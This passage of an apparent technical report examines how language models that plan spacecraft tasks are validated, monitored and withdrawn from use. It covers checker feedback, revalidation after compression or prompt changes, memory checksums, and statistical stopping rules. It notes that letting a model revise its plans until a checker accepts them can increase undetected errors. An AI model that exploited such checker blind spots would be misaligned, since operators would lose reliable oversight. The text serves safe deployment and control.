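| Ministral3-8B | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| Fixed rules | 92% | 92% | 57% |

The fixed rules beat both compact models until the wording of the requests changed. On the terse requests, the rules led to valid trajectories in 85 cases, but 25 of them did not meet the request.

A checker that returned error messages raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on the development requests from 75% to 88%. Two rounds of correction gave the full benefit. In most of the remaining errors, the model misread the request but wrote a plan in the correct form, so the checker could not detect the mistake.

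This improvement may come with more undetected errors. Without corrections, the checker rejected inconsistent plans, and the system produced 76 trajectories, of which 73 met the request and three were undetected errors. With corrections, 12 requests still had the wrong plan. If most of those plans produced trajectories, the system would complete more requests correctly but also make more undetected errors. An operator who can tolerate few errors might be better off rejecting an inconsistent plan than letting the model revise it until it passes.

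The test used requests generated from templates and simulated flights, so real operators may get different results. It still favours having the larger model interpret requests, since they usually come from the ground, where the operator can check the finished plan before sending it up. A compact model on board is more useful for events that the spacecraft detects itself and that cannot wait for a reply, such as an unexpected sensor reading.

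### Changes that void the old results

Test results apply only to the version tested, so when the model changes, it should go back to running alongside the existing method until it passes new tests. The monitor's verification remains valid as long as the monitor, the vehicle and the limits stay the same.

Compressing a model to fit on a spacecraft also creates a new version of it. Developers compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. In *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the compressed model should behave as much as possible like the one that engineers validated on the ground. By this standard, a change in behaviour is unvalidated even if it raises accuracy.

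Deng and colleagues measure how much the compressed model differs from the original by comparing their probabilities for each next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If its average is K, the two models can be sampled so that they choose different tokens at most √(K / 2) of the time on the test text. A divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a difference on up to 10% of tokens. One changed token could turn "above" into "below", so the operator still has to test the compressed model on the actual task. Deng and colleagues used general texts and computers on the ground, and they set no acceptable value for K. They also note that the European space industry's handbook on machine learning does not yet cover LLMs.

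The NAVI-Orbital paper presents it as an advantage that an operator can give the satellite a new task by uploading a new prompt, without revalidating its software. That is reasonable when the model is finding railway stations in photographs, but if it proposed engine burns, the new prompt would create an untested system.

Radiation can change a model without an upload, by flipping bits in the computer's memory. The spacecraft should therefore check the stored model against a known checksum before using it. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) reports that engineers did a related check for an image model on the space station, confirming that its parameters and outputs were identical to those of the version validated on the ground.

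### A stopping rule with numbers

An unchanged model may also turn out to be worse than its tests suggested. Operators should decide in advance how many errors would make them stop delegating to it, since people who depend on a system can usually find an excuse for its latest failure.

Suppose the claim is at most one undetected error in 1,000 results, and later checks find some errors among the first 500. A model that just meets the claim would make 0.5 errors in 500 results on average. If errors are independent, the chance of at least two is

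1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5) = 9%

If the claim is true, the chance of at least three errors is 1.4%. Three errors are therefore enough to reject the claim at the 5% level, and the model should no longer be allowed to act. Two errors could easily be bad luck, but they justify an investigation.

The rule detects a very bad model much more reliably than a slightly bad one.

| True rate of undetected errors | Chance of at least three in 500 results |
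|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.3% | 19% |
| 0.5% | 46% |
| 1% | 88% |

An operator who applies the rule to each new block of 500 results will also stop some good models. Over 20 blocks, a model that just meets the claim has a 25% chance of triggering the rule at least once. That may be acceptable, because stopping a good model only means running a new round of tests.

A monitor needs a stricter rule. If engineers have claimed that it rejects every burn whose unpowered path enters the forbidden zone, and it accepts even one such burn, the claim is false and the operator should stop at once, however good the model's record is.

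The counting rule works only if errors surface soon. Suppose a model produces 500 results a year with a true error rate of 1%, and each error takes three years to surface. If errors surfaced at once, the operator would find the third after about seven months, on average. With the delay, the operator finds it after about three years and seven months, by which time the model has made about 18 errors. The operator sees no errors for the first three years and may give the model more authority as a result.

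Part of the remedy is to count only results old enough for an error to have surfaced. If two errors appear among 500 results, but only 50 are old enough, the rate to use is two in 50. A model that met the claimed error rate would make two or more errors in 50 results only about 0.1% of the time.

This correction makes the count more accurate, but collecting it takes just as long. For some work, people can look for errors instead of waiting, for instance by comparing a random sample of extracted doses with the original reports. They cannot do this for a claim that a drug is safe over five years of use. A stopping rule for that claim would take effect only after patients had taken the drug for years, so it cannot justify letting a model make the decision.
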